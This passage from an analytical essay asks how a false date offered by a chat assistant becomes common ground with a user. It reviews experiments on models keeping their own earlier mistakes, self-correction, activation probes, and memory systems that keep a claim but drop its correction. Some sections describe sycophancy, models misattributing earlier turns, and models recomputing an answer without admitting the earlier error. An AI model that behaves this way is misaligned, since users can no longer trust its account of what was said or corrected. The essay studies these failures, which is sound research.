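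For people, acceptance and commitment mostly go together, and *Scorekeeping* (2018) treats them as complementary descriptions of assertion, which both proposes an addition to the common ground and commits the speaker. With a chat model, one can exist without the other. If a developer writes "1665" into the assistant's turn by hand, the user will hold the assistant to that date, and on a commitment account they are right to, although the model never produced it. If a summary of a long conversation drops the date, the model can no longer treat it as true. On Stalnaker's account, the parties then presuppose different things, but the assistant's commitment stands until somebody withdraws it.

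The commitment view also has a difficulty, because a person who is committed to a claim can be embarrassed by it or blamed for it, and it is doubtful that a model can. The practical part of commitment still applies, in that a user is entitled to rely on what the assistant has told them and to be told if it changes its answer.

The table applies this method to the Great Fire conversation, with two invented turns added at the end. The last column shows the common ground, which eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Pragmatics* defines as the overlap between the parties' commitments.

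| Turn | The user's commitments | The assistant's commitments | False claims in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user asks when the Great Fire was | There was such a fire | None yet | None |
| 2. The assistant answers 1665 | No change | There was such a fire; **date**: it was in 1665 | None |
| 3. The user repeats the date and draws two conclusions | Adds the date; **plague link**: it broke out at the height of the plague; **anniversary**: the 350th fell in 2015 | Adds the anniversary, which follows from the date | Date, anniversary |
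| 4. The assistant agrees and suggests the panel title "Two Disasters, One Year" | No change | Adds the plague link; **title**: the plague's height and the fire fell in one year | Date, anniversary, plague link |
| 5. The user sends the panel to the printer | Adds the title | No change | All four |

Three of the four false claims depend on another false claim. The anniversary and the plague link depend on the date, and the title depends on the plague link. Searching the conversation for "1665" would find the date but miss "2015" and "Two Disasters, One Year". Under the rule Robinson and colleagues used, retracting the date would remove only the date from the store. The other three claims would stay until somebody noticed what they depended on.

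### Counting one source twice

By turn 5 the user and the assistant agree on four claims, two contributed by each. All four derive from one answer the assistant gave, although they appear to come from two sources that support each other.

A short calculation shows what goes wrong if either party treats the agreement as evidence. Suppose that, on the model's own knowledge, the probability that the fire was in 1665 is 0.7. (The figure is invented.) The odds are then 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. To update on a new piece of evidence, multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who took "Right, 1665" for independent confirmation might give it a ratio of 3:

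- (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × 3 = 7, and odds of 7 to 1 are a probability of 7/8, or 0.875.

But a user who is only repeating what the assistant told them would have written "Right, 1665" whether the date was true or false. The correct ratio is therefore 1:

- (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × 1 ≈ 2.33, which is still a probability of 0.7.

The error grows with repetition. If the user mentions 1665 twice more and each mention again gets a ratio of 3, the probability rises to about 0.95 and then 0.98, even though neither mention adds new evidence about the fire.

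A ratio of exactly 1 is slightly too low for users in general, because some would have caught the mistake. Suppose one user in five knows the right year and would object to a wrong one, while everyone else repeats whatever they read. An echo is then certain if the date is right and has a probability of 0.8 if it is wrong. That makes the ratio 1.25 and raises the probability that the date is right from 0.7 to about 0.74. The ratio is probably even lower for someone who has just asked for the date, since they are less likely to know it.

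The user's remark about the plague would be evidence if they had independently remembered that the fire and the plague came together. But the word "So" suggests that they worked it out from the date, in which case the remark adds no evidence. The user can likewise mistake the assistant's agreement in turn 4 for a second opinion.

Models do not carry out this calculation explicitly, and the arithmetic can't show that they make the error, but it does provide a standard for judging them. A model that becomes more confident in its own date because the user repeated it is overcounting the evidence, unless it has some evidence that the user had another source. The transcript contains a clue that the user got the date from the assistant, since the assistant mentioned 1665 first.

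### What counts as false common ground

A claim is false common ground between a user and an assistant at some point in their conversation if all of these hold:

1. The claim is false.
2. Each party treats it as true, by answering, calculating, advising or acting as though it were.
3. Each party also treats the other as accepting it, by relying on it without arguing for it or marking it as doubtful.

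The third condition makes the definition of a shared premise stricter than that of a shared commitment. Both parties are committed to the date from turn 3, but the assistant first relies on the user's acceptance in turn 4, when it suggests a title that makes sense only if the date is accepted. A claim can become a shared premise no matter who introduced it or whether anyone believes it. An open supposition such as "Imagine the fire had been in 1665" does not qualify, because both parties keep in mind that it is only a supposition. Stalnaker's man with the martini is an example of a harmless shared premise, since nothing else depends on what he is drinking.

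**Hallucination** is the usual word for a model stating something false or made up as fact. It takes only one party and one turn, so the assistant's answer in turn 2 would be a hallucination even if the user had never read it. False common ground can also arise without a hallucination, for example if a user pastes in a page with a misprint and the assistant works from it.

**Misunderstanding** is nearly the opposite of false common ground. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) defines it as a divergence between the meaning a speaker intended and the meaning the listener reconstructed. Abbaschian is most concerned with cases that neither party notices, and false common ground also goes unnoticed. He cites a finding that people start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes of conversation, but a repair aimed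 at misunderstandings would not have helped the museum user, who understood the assistant perfectly.

**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to give up accuracy to side with the user. If the user had opened with "The Great Fire was in 1665, wasn't it?" and the assistant had agreed despite knowing better, sycophancy would have produced the false common ground. In the actual example, the assistant made the mistake unprompted. Sycophancy might still stop it from correcting the date later if the user seems attached to it.

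**Misreporting the conversation** means making an error about what somebody said earlier. William Bensen calls such errors "trace mutations" in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) and describes two cases. In one, a frustrated programmer wrote that they would some day build back into a software framework and unify it, but today they needed to escape. The model endorsed this and offered a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'", which Bensen reads as turning a promise into a prohibition. In the other, a user asked whether "we" were sneaking the wrong material into a methodology section, and the model answered that "you've been sneaking" it in, leaving out its own share of the writing.

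Both cases come from Bensen's own sessions, and he alone did the coding. He also showed the programmer's exchange to models from ten families in 40 scripted sessions, revising the prompts along the way, and none identified the reversal without help. Bensen takes this as a sign of how hard such errors are to notice. It could equally mean that the models read the reply, plausibly, as a ban on putting things off today. Two hand-picked cases can't show how common the problem is.

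The Great Fire transcript, by contrast, is an accurate record of a false claim. But the two problems could combine. If the assistant wrote in turn 4, "As you mentioned, the fire was in 1665", it would be crediting the user with its own date, and anyone reading on from there would think the date came from the user. Bensen uses the term "projective reassignment" for cases where a model attributes its own content to the user, but he classifies neither of his two cases that way.

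### The lock-in argument

False common ground would be a minor nuisance if it were as easy to clear up as any other mistake. The argument that it is not, and that the user's echo is to blame, has six premises:

1. The assistant takes the user's echo as acceptance of the claim.
2. Both parties presuppose accepted claims in later turns.
3. The model leans on its own earlier text, including its mistakes.
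4. The echo gives the claim more weight with the model than the assistant's statement alone did.
5. Having echoed the claim, the user becomes less likely to object to it.
6. A late repair is harder to make, and less complete, than an early one.

The conclusion is that an echo makes a false claim harder to correct. It depends mostly on premises 4 and 5, because they compare a conversation that contains an echo with one that doesn't. Premise 3 could be true of every mistake a model makes, whatever the user replies. Premise 1 is open to the objection that an echo is better evidence of understanding than of agreement.

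Premise 2 follows almost directly from Stalnaker's definitions, so it predicts very little about what a model will write next. To support the conclusion, it has to be a claim about behaviour, namely that after accepting something, people and models go on to use it without re-examining it.

This is plausible for people, within limits. Stalnaker defines acceptance relative to a purpose, and one conversation can serve several purposes. A user who accepts 1665 while sketching a timeline may well look it up before paying for a printed panel, where a mistake would cost money. Premise 2 would then hold for the sketch but not for the panel.

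It is unclear whether a model's reuse of a claim depends on the user accepting it. Chen and colleagues' models barely distinguished proposals the user had agreed to from ones the user had ignored. If models treat facts the same way, an assistant will reuse 1665 as readily after "Thanks" as after "Right, 1665". Premise 2 would still be true of echoed claims, but it would be equally true of claims nobody echoed, so it would give no reason to blame the echo. Lewis's rule also suggests that an echo is unnecessary, since a presupposition can come into force merely because nobody objected.

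Presupposing a claim also doesn't protect it from challenge, since anyone can say "wait a minute." Among people, this can be awkward because it derails the topic and may embarrass the speaker. But a user preparing a museum display would be grateful if an assistant wrote, "The fire was in 1666, so the date needs correcting before you print." Experiments are needed to measure how often models challenge false presuppositions. When they don't, it is probably because they did not notice the error, rather than because correcting it would be awkward.

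Stalnaker's formal model also exaggerates how far a false premise spreads, because it assumes that people presuppose everything that follows from what they presuppose. In his example, two Californians' lights go out. If they both take it for granted that a power cut stops the clocks, it immediately becomes common ground that the clocks have stopped. He concedes that real people may miss a consequence, or may not be sure that the other person has seen it. The museum user drew two conclusions from the date 1665 and could have drawn dozens. Claims that depend on a premise accumulate as people use it, so a wrong date that comes up only once leaves one thing to correct.

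A modest version of premise 2 survives these objections. Once both parties have accepted a claim, they tend to use it without argument for the purpose at hand until somebody reopens it, and each time they use it they may add another claim that depends on it. This is enough to explain how a wrong year could affect the title of a panel that never mentions the year.

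## Why models keep to their own earlier mistakes

The third premise of the lock-in argument is that a model relies on its own earlier text, including its mistakes. If it does, the date 1665 already has some influence on the assistant before the user replies. Researchers test this by changing the assistant's turns and leaving the user's alone. They delete the earlier replies, insert errors into them, or move the same error into someone else's turn.

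### Deleting the earlier replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues had four models write new answers to the users' messages in 350 logged conversations, with either the full history or a reduced version. GPT-5 compared the answers. A researcher checked 80 of its judgments on quality and agreed with 74.

| What the model received | Answers compared with those from the full history |
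|---|---|
| The user's messages, with each earlier reply cut to one sentence | About as good or better for most models |
| Only the previous exchange and the new message | About as good for most models |
| The user's messages, with a placeholder for each earlier reply | Modestly worse |
| Only the new message | Much worse |

Quality holds up partly because many messages don't depend on the history. The researchers estimate that 36.4% of messages were self-contained. Others need the assistant's words. For example, when a user asks for references and then complains that the second one doesn't work, the list they mean is only in the assistant's turn.

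A model can evidently do without most of what it has written, and some of that text may mislead it. Huang and colleagues tested models on 103 school arithmetic word problems, which suit the question because each has one right answer, and revealed each problem piece by piece. Models solved some of the problems only when their earlier replies were removed. In those replies, the researchers found details that the model had invented early on and then treated as given. In one case, the model kept to a faulty line of reasoning until it answered that the problem was impossible.

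Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, ran a similar test with an extra control, in which the pieces of each problem arrived together in one message. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved 90.2% of problems given whole, 87.4% when the pieces arrived together, and 65.9% when they arrived one at a time and it replied to each. Breaking up the problem therefore lowered accuracy by about 3 points, and spreading the pieces over several turns lowered it by about another 21.

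The model's interim replies seem to explain much of that second loss. Lin and colleagues took 537 cases in which the model had committed to a wrong answer in an interim reply, and masked the phrases that stated it. In 324 of them, the model had rated its old answer at least as likely as the right one, and masking shifted it towards the right one by an average of 0.86 in log-probability. In the other 213, the model already preferred the right answer, and masking made almost no difference (0.005).

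### How often mistakes carry over in real chats

Huang and colleagues looked for carried-over errors in ordinary use, where people rarely present a word problem in five parts. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 replies that GPT-5.2 had written in 150 logged conversations. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%), spread over 59 of the conversations.

In the largest group, with 39 replies, GPT-5.2 kept to an assumption from an earlier reply instead of following the user's latest instruction. Another 30 reused unsuitable code. Only 27, or 3.7% of all the replies, repeated a false fact from an earlier reply, as in the Great Fire example.

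That 3.7% alone doesn't show how likely a model is to repeat a false fact. We would also need to know how many replies came after a false fact that was relevant to them. If false facts were rare in these conversations, GPT-5.2 may have repeated most of them.

The researchers also tested whether long histories cause such errors regardless of their content. They took the flagged replies in the three largest groups, replaced all the earlier assistant turns with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All the errors disappeared, so length alone doesn't explain them. For false facts, though, this result is close to guaranteed, since a model can't repeat a claim from a reply that has been removed. A fairer comparison would also have regenerated the answers with the original history, because some of the errors might have disappeared by chance.

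The earlier replies in these conversations came from the logs, where the assistant was a GPT-4 model, so GPT-5.2 was continuing another model's mistakes as though they were its own. In one of the tests with unrelated text, it apologised for its earlier replies, calling them "unrelated garbage text". So a model can reject earlier replies attributed to it, at least when the fault is obvious.

### Planting a wrong answer

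Lin and colleagues also tested the effect directly. They gave Qwen3-8B a word problem with all the information needed to solve it, followed by an assistant turn saying that it had already solved the problem. The turn gave a wrong number, usually off by one, as the result of its "checked calculation" and showed no working. When the user then asked for the final answer, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%.

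Accuracy fell less, to 63.1%, when the user offered the same wrong number as a hint from "a previous verified calculation". Lin and colleagues warn against concluding that the model trusts itself more than the user, because the two versions differ in more than the speaker. The user told the model to use the number if it was consistent with the problem, which encourages the model to check it. The assistant's version ended with a separate request to give the final answer now, which may have led the model to skip the calculation.

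The test does show that a bare claim of having checked can lead a model to accept a wrong answer to a problem it could easily solve. Errors can also lead to more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of wrong answers in a model's history on long, repetitive tasks. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made, and this still happened in larger models without a reasoning mode.

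### The same error from two speakers

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) compared speakers more closely. He placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and recorded how often the model still reached the right result. Some errors were trivial, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and others were faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions.

His measure, which he calls the self-correction blind spot, is:

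- blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the fraction by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own output instead of the user's message. If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message and 28% of the same errors in its own output, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average across 14 models without a reasoning mode was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models on which the test could be run, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

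The models corrected these errors when the user made them, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. Tsui attributes it largely to training data. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "hold on", in several collections of text used to train chat models. The typical example in ordinary chat data contained none. In two large collections made for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

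Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, with no further training. The model could already correct the error but needed a cue to do so.

Tsui found a second way to trigger self-correction, by changing the internal activations of two small models (the numbers a model computes as it processes text). He took the average difference between a model's activations when an error was its own and when it was the user's. Shifting the activations towards those for user errors made the model correct its own errors more often, while a shift of the same size in a random direction mostly did not. The word "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it probably works in a different way.

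Tsui acknowledges a confound. The model continues in the middle of its turn when the error is its own, but begins a new turn when the error is the user's. The Great Fire case falls between the two, because the date is in an earlier assistant turn and the model begins a new turn after the user replies. The blind spot in that situation could well be smaller than 64.5%.

### Planted errors and natural ones

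The figure is also much smaller when the errors are real. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own mistakes as if a user had written them. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them.

These numbers are consistent with the 64.5% because the two are shares of different sets of errors. The blind spot is a share of the errors a model can correct when they come from a user. The lower range is a share of all the errors a model made and missed, many of which it may have been unable to recognise wherever they appeared. For example, a model that has learned the wrong date for the fire, 1665, will accept that date from a user as readily as from itself.

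Tsui treats 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. When a model misses an error both in its own text and in someone else's, his test can't show whether it lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. Still, the range usefully qualifies the headline result, because it suggests that for most natural mistakes, making the model see its own text as someone else's would not be enough.

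### Checking a claim and flagging it

A model may also work out that something is wrong without mentioning it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning. They kept only the problems where the model continued for two turns without correcting the step, then asked it to audit its reasoning. In the comparison conditions, they also repeated the false step verbatim in a user's message, a tool's output or a block labelled as memory.

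A correction counted only if the model explicitly identified the step as wrong. The table shows how often five of the models did this, as a percentage of arithmetic problems.

| Model | In its own reasoning only | Repeated in a user's message | Repeated as memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 60 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17 | 43 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 90 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
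| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning) | 77 | 93 | 93 |

In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the new labels produced a significant gain, and the best label added between 23 and 93 percentage points. Repetition alone does not explain this, because with Qwen2.5-72B, repeating the step inside the model's own reasoning added only 7 points. Putting the step in brackets or tags with no speaker attached raised the rate from 17% to between 33% and 40%, so part of the benefit comes from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text.

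The final answers changed much less. Models often recalculated and got the right result even when they never mentioned the false step. When told that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, Qwen2.5-72B likewise recomputed the answer but rarely named the mistake. Chen, Su and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but had not learned to point to a piece of their own reasoning and reject it. They call this ability addressability.

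A silent recalculation would pass a benchmark that scores only final answers, but the assistant needs to tell the museum user that the earlier date was wrong. If it simply wrote 1666 in its next draft, the user might not notice the change, and the claims that depend on the old date would remain.

Silent correction is not reliable either. In another test, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim planted in its own reasoning about 83% of the time, on problems it had previously solved correctly. When the same claim came from an outside source, the model adopted it at most 3.3% of the time, but an instruction to trust the source without checking raised the rate to 70%. The 83% rate seems to conflict with the finding about silent recalculation, though the two tests used different prompts and selected problems differently, which may explain the discrepancy.

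Each combination had only about 30 problems, and the researchers selected ones where the model had already failed. The gains therefore show how a label affects those difficult cases, not how often models typically correct themselves. They also complicate the lock-in argument, because a user who writes "Right, 1665" puts the date in a user's turn, where models were more likely to challenge it.

### What the model's activations reveal

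In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) investigated why models stand by answers they could recognise as wrong. They asked three small models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City." A model might answer "Hillary Clinton" but name a different city when asked separately where she was born. The researchers kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted in this way, then let the model continue writing after the answer. Retraction rates ranged from 1.5% to 26%.

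Yang and Jia then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to separate right from wrong answers on unrelated quiz questions. They interpret its output as the model's momentary belief about whether the answer it has just given is correct. On the models' own answers, the probe predicted correctness poorly but was much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. While writing "Hillary Clinton", the model was typically in the same internal state as when it gave a correct answer, even though it had the fact that ruled her out.

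To test whether this state causes retraction, they pushed the activations at the end of the answer towards "correct" or "incorrect". Pushing towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of the time, and pushing towards "correct" brought retractions close to zero. This is good evidence that the state causes retraction, but pushing the activations is a bad remedy because the models retracted right answers along with wrong ones. In one version of the test, half of Llama-3.1-8B's retractions were of correct answers, the same share as if it had retracted every answer in a set where half were correct.

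Whether a model retracts a wrong answer depends partly on whether it keeps writing. Llama-3.1-8B stopped right after 74% of its answers to the questions about birthplaces and professions, which left it no room to reconsider. When the researchers added the word "is" to make it continue, it retracted 57% of its wrong answers, up from 26%. Adding "is" had no effect on a second set of questions, about celebrities' parents. An assistant that answers "The Great Fire of London was in 1665" and stops has likewise missed its first chance to notice that the date is wrong.

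The internal state can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a similar probe on Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to distinguish true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed conversations in which the assistant came to claim that it was conscious, or endorsed the spiritual power of chakras. By the end, the probe's readings on those topics had reversed, and it classified false answers as true. Its readings on general science questions stayed roughly the same.

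The model's answers changed too. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, while accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The effect would be similar if another model had written the conversation, which fits the finding that GPT-5.2 carried over errors from GPT-4's replies.

In another test, the user asked the assistant to review the conversation, and the assistant criticised its own earlier claims at length. This moved the readings part of the way back, but false answers about chakras still did not register as clearly false. If the same holds for ordinary mistakes, an assistant could admit an error and still tend to repeat it.

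That condition is far from certain. Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations, most of them extreme, and they think the model was playing a role rather than changing what it believes. Two results support this interpretation. The readings swung back and forth when the model took alternate sides in an argument, and they hardly moved after a science-fiction story that the conversation presented as fiction. An assistant that gets one date wrong is not obviously playing a role. The study still suggests caution about using Yang and Jia's method late in a conversation, since a probe trained on isolated questions may be inaccurate by then. In one replayed conversation, pushing the activations in a given direction had the opposite of its usual effect.

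### When the transcript becomes a summary or a memory

One possible remedy is to delete or shorten the history. The one-sentence summaries in Huang and colleagues' experiment worked well, and they cut the typical answer's length by about a quarter because the models stopped rehashing old replies. But the researchers counted carried-over errors only with full histories and with unrelated text, so it is unclear how many false facts a summary would pass on. An accurate summary can still repeat a mistake, as in "The assistant gave the date of the Great Fire as 1665" (the fire was in 1666).

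Software with long-term memory may also keep a claim but lose the objection to it. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial products that extract short notes from a conversation and give them to the model in later ones. In the invented conversations they used, a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morals, and the assistant often pushed back. The researchers then asked a related question and measured how often the model switched from the right answer to the one the misconception implied.

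GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions when given the full conversation and on 41.2% when given notes from a product called Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. The effect on the science and medicine questions was far smaller, with GPT-5.2 going from 1.1% to 3.5%.

The notes caused much of this, because they tended to record what the user thought and leave out the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate on the moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). The rate fell to 6.9% when the user had explicitly conceded the point. Replacing the notes with a summary of similar length that kept track of who said what reduced the rate from 41.0% to 12.8%, which was still about twice the rate with the full conversation.

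Bensal and colleagues studied users' misconceptions, and their results might not apply to an assistant's own mistakes. A system that ignores the assistant's turns would not store "1665" from the original answer, but it might well store it from the user's reply, as a note that the user is preparing a display on the fire of 1665. The date would then return in a later conversation as a fact about the user.

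### Which findings hold for reasoning models

Most of the large effects come from models that answer without reasoning first. Many current models can reason before answering, and some, like the Qwen3 family, can do either, so the two modes can be compared in the same models. The table shows how often models in Tsui's tests reached the right answer after a planted error presented as their own, averaged over his three sets of problems.

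| Model | Without reasoning | With "Wait" added | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 12% | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33% | 86% | 88% |

Reasoning models generally had a small blind spot in his tests, and sometimes a negative one, meaning they recovered better from their own errors than from the user's. Sinha and colleagues found that turning on reasoning stopped Qwen3 models from making more mistakes after a history full of wrong answers. In a small check by Chen, Su and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 flagged the false step every time, whatever the label. Yang and Jia left reasoning models out of their study because these models retract so often. The 64.5% gap and the 26% ceiling on retraction should therefore not be quoted as facts about reasoning models.

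Reasoning helped less in other studies. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, found that turning reasoning on improved all five model families that had the option, by 7 to 14 points, but helped least with the tendency to act too early. Removing the assistant's earlier turns reduced the model's self-made errors in one kind of task but made it forget minor requirements in another. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from a detectable failure in their working two to three times as often as ordinary models on some tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but less often on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading.

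GPT-5.2, the most relevant counterexample, was reasoning at a medium setting when it produced the 14.3% of replies with carried-over errors, so the ability to reason did not prevent them in ordinary conversations. The planted errors were mostly in arithmetic or logic, where a model that works through the problem again will find the contradiction. Nothing in the museum conversation requires working out the date again, so a reasoning model asked for a panel title may focus on the wording and copy the year from the transcript.

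None of these experiments measures how often a leading model of late 2026 repeats a false date when it could have recalled the correct one. Given GPT-5.2's record, this probably still happens, though much less often than the figures for older models suggest. The risk is probably greatest when the next request uses the date without giving the model a reason to reconsider it.

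## Whether the user's echo makes the mistake harder to undo

After the user writes "Right, 1665", the model receives the wrong date from two speakers. This could make the mistake easier or harder to correct, and there are good reasons to expect either.

In the experiments on speaker roles, models challenged an error more readily in a user's message than in their own output. If ordinary chat works the same way, a user's echo should make the mistake easier to correct, because the mistake then also appears in a message the model is more willing to question.

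If models defer to users, a user's echo could make the mistake harder to undo. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models objected less to a false statement when the user only mentioned it while asking for information than when the user asked them to verify it. When they did correct a false statement, they often mixed the correction with agreement, which made it easy to miss. They also objected less to statements the user credited to a textbook than to ones credited to a friend. A user who sounds sure of the date might therefore make the model less likely to question it, even though the date originally came from the model.

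The lock-in argument works only if the pessimistic prediction is right, because its fourth premise is that an echo gives the claim more weight than the assistant's statement alone. The two effects might also cancel out. To find out, an experimenter has to hold the model's wrong answer fixed and change only what the user says next.

### Agreeing compared with asking again

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) made this comparison by having models answer short factual questions and then continuing each conversation with different user messages. Each message asked again, agreed or objected, and could also include a right or wrong answer.

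The main test put 200 quiz questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It got 119 right and 81 wrong at the first attempt.

| The user's next message | Wrong answers put right (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again, and says to keep the answer unless sure it was wrong | 0 | 5 |
| Asks again in two words | 4 | 12 |
| Agrees, then asks again | 2 | 8 |
| Repeats the model's answer and calls it correct | 0 | 2 |
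| Objects without giving an answer | 12 | 71 |
| Gives the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

"Right, 1665" is closest to the fourth message, which repeats the model's answer and calls it correct. After that message, the model corrected none of its mistakes, but it also corrected none when the user asked again in the standard wording. After plain agreement, it corrected two. By this measure, agreeing did no more harm than asking again.

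Whether the user's message included an answer made far more difference than how it was framed, for example as an objection. When the user gave the right answer without saying that the model was wrong, the model corrected 57 of its 81 mistakes. When the user simply stated a wrong answer, the model changed 77 of its 119 right answers. Objecting without giving an answer mostly made the model's answers less stable, and its accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%. When the user objected and gave the right answer, some right answers were counted as "lost", but according to Tran, at least 80% of these were automatic scoring errors.

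The pattern held for other open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. In 12 combinations of model and question set, asking again corrected 0 to 11 of 200 answers, while objecting with the right answer corrected 48 to 116. In all the full-size tests that Tran kept, objecting with the right answer corrected at least four times as many mistakes as either asking again or agreeing. Everyday rewordings of the messages made little difference.

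Llama-3-8B was the model most likely to correct itself without help. On one question set, it corrected 8 answers when the user asked again and 11 when the user agreed. On another, it corrected 11 when the user asked again and 10 when the user agreed. Neither result suggests that the user's agreement made it less likely to correct itself.

### The floor effect

These counts do not show that an echo is harmless. Asking again in the standard wording corrected none of Qwen2.5-7B's mistakes, so the user's agreement could not have reduced the number of corrections. Statisticians call this a floor effect because the comparison condition is already at the bottom of the scale.

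Corrections were rare partly because the standard message told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure. The two-word version is a more neutral baseline. With it, the model corrected four mistakes, compared with none when the user repeated the answer approvingly. That difference is consistent with the lock-in argument, but a split at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight even if the two messages were equally effective.

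The sample would have to be much larger to help. If asking again corrected 5% of mistakes and an echo halved that to 2.5%, an experimenter would need roughly 900 mistakes per condition, by the usual formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 40 per condition would be enough if the rates were 60% and 30%. A better experiment would therefore start with mistakes that models often correct after a neutral reply.

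Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found the same floor effect with far more questions. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it the answer of a fictitious second model, which agreed, disagreed or was blanked out. When Gemma could see its own first answer, it never changed that answer after agreement or a blank. Each condition had 2,000 questions, chosen so that about a quarter of the first answers would be wrong.

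Gemma seems to have kept its answer in large part because it could see it. Across all kinds of advice, it changed its mind 13.1% of the time when its answer was visible and 32.5% when the researchers hid it. Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice. This is consistent with a user's echo influencing a model less than an objection does.

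### Signs that are not at the floor

Confidence can rise or fall even when the answer stays put, so it offers another way to look for an effect. Tran measured it in four ways for Qwen2.5-7B, and agreeing and asking again came out almost the same on all of them:

- The confidence that the model stated fell by 0.10 after either message.
- The likelihood it gave to the words of its answer rose by 0.14 after either.
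- The reading of a probe for correctness, trained on its first answers, rose by 0.15 after either.
- The probability it gave when asked whether its answer was true rose by 0.002 after agreement and 0.007 after asking again.

Qwen2.5-7B did not become more confident after the user agreed than after a bare request to answer again. If it had treated the agreement as independent evidence, its confidence should have risen more after agreement, so on this evidence it did not count one source twice. These averages include right answers, but the probe's readings on mistakes alone were just as close, rising by 0.324 after agreement and 0.321 after the repeat request.

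Results from other models were less consistent. When Qwen2.5-14B kept a mistake, the probe's reading rose by about 0.12 after the user agreed and fell by 0.10 after the user asked again, which is consistent with lock-in. With Llama-3-8B, the reading rose more after the user asked again (0.20) than after the user agreed (0.12). Tran ran these checks after seeing the main results. It is also unclear what the probe measures, because its reading rose both when Qwen2.5-7B kept a mistake and when the model adopted the right answer.

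The right answers provide a second clue, because the model did sometimes abandon them. If a model is more likely to keep an answer that the user repeats, right answers should become more stable too. Qwen2.5-7B lost 12 of them after the two-word request, 5 after the standard request, and 2 after the user repeated the answer and called it correct. This is the best sign in Tran's data that an echo stabilises an answer. It is modest, because the difference from the standard request is small and the model may just have copied the answer from the user's message. But copying would also be enough to bring back a mistake that the model was about to drop.

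### Mistakes that outlast the conversation

Tran also followed the 81 mistakes that Qwen2.5-7B repeated when the user first asked again. Repeating the question corrected only three of them by the tenth turn. Starting a new chat corrected none, but this is not very informative because the models always output the most likely next word, so the same question would nearly always get the same answer. When the user supplied the right answer, the model corrected between 75% and 95% of the mistakes, depending on the phrasing.

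Two follow-up studies, which fixed the success criterion in advance, covered 590 such mistakes by four models of up to 32 billion parameters. By the main scoring method, models corrected fewer than 15% of the mistakes in response to any message that didn't contain an answer. Tran then added one sentence from a reference document to the conversation. Models corrected 67% to 76% of their mistakes when the sentence contained the answer and 2% to 12% when it did not. Sentences without the answer also lowered accuracy on questions the models had got right, from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

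Most of these mistakes seem to come from gaps in the models' knowledge. When Qwen2.5-7B could abstain, it did so on 94% of the questions it kept getting wrong, but also on 62% of those it kept getting right. A user's echo can't make a mistake harder for a model to correct if the model has no better answer. The date of the Great Fire is different, because a current assistant has almost certainly learned the right year. Mistakes the model could correct matter most for the lock-in argument, and Tran's data contain very few of them.

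Tran's results also come from questions with short answers, and none of the prompts in the follow-up tests asked the model to reason. Tran withdrew the results for Qwen3, which can reason before answering, because the length limit had cut off its output. The study did not include the leading commercial models.

### When the user introduces the falsehood

A user who echoes a mistake may also build on it. The museum user drew conclusions from the date and might later ask a question that takes it for granted. Researchers have tested how models handle such questions, but mostly with false premises that the user introduced.

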